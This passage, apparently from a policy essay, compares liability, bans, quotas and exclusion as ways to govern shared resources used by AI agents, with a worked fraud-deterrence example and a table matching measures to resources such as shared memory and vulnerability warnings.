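Under liability, an operator has to compensate the people its agents harm. This can deter frauds that a ban can't, because the payment depends on the victims' losses and not on how much the operator values the library. Suppose a fraud earns 100 units and costs its victims 200. If there is a 60% chance that the operator has to compensate them in full, the expected payment is 120 units, which is more than the fraud earns. The threat of a ban would deter the fraud only if it earned less than 54 units.

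Liability works even when the fraudster already has a copy of every skill. But victims have to find the operator, and the operator needs enough money to pay. Tang and Saadé warn that existing law on contracts, products and people who act for others only partly covers AI agents, so some victims may have nobody to sue. Liability reduces the need for a gate, but it does not remove the loss of privacy, because it also requires records that connect agents to operators.

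#### Matching the measure to the resource

| Resource | Measure likely to work best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finished skill, such as translation | Checks before publication, plus liability for misuse | A banned operator can keep or obtain a copy |
| Shared memory | Checks on new entries and bans on bad contributors | Most of the danger comes from what people add |
| Ordinary hosted tool | Limits on the number and kind of calls | Honest users lose little |
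| Flaw-finding tool | Limits on its targets, and exclusion for anyone who tries to evade them | The limits also cover defectors whom nobody has detected |
| Early warnings of software flaws | Exclusion | Nobody can control what a reader does with a warning |
| Computing time | Quotas, then exclusion | A refused job leaves room for someone else's |

Exclusion has the clearest advantage with early warnings. Checking a warning before publishing it makes it more accurate, but that also helps attackers, and compensation may come too late if an attack has shut down a hospital.
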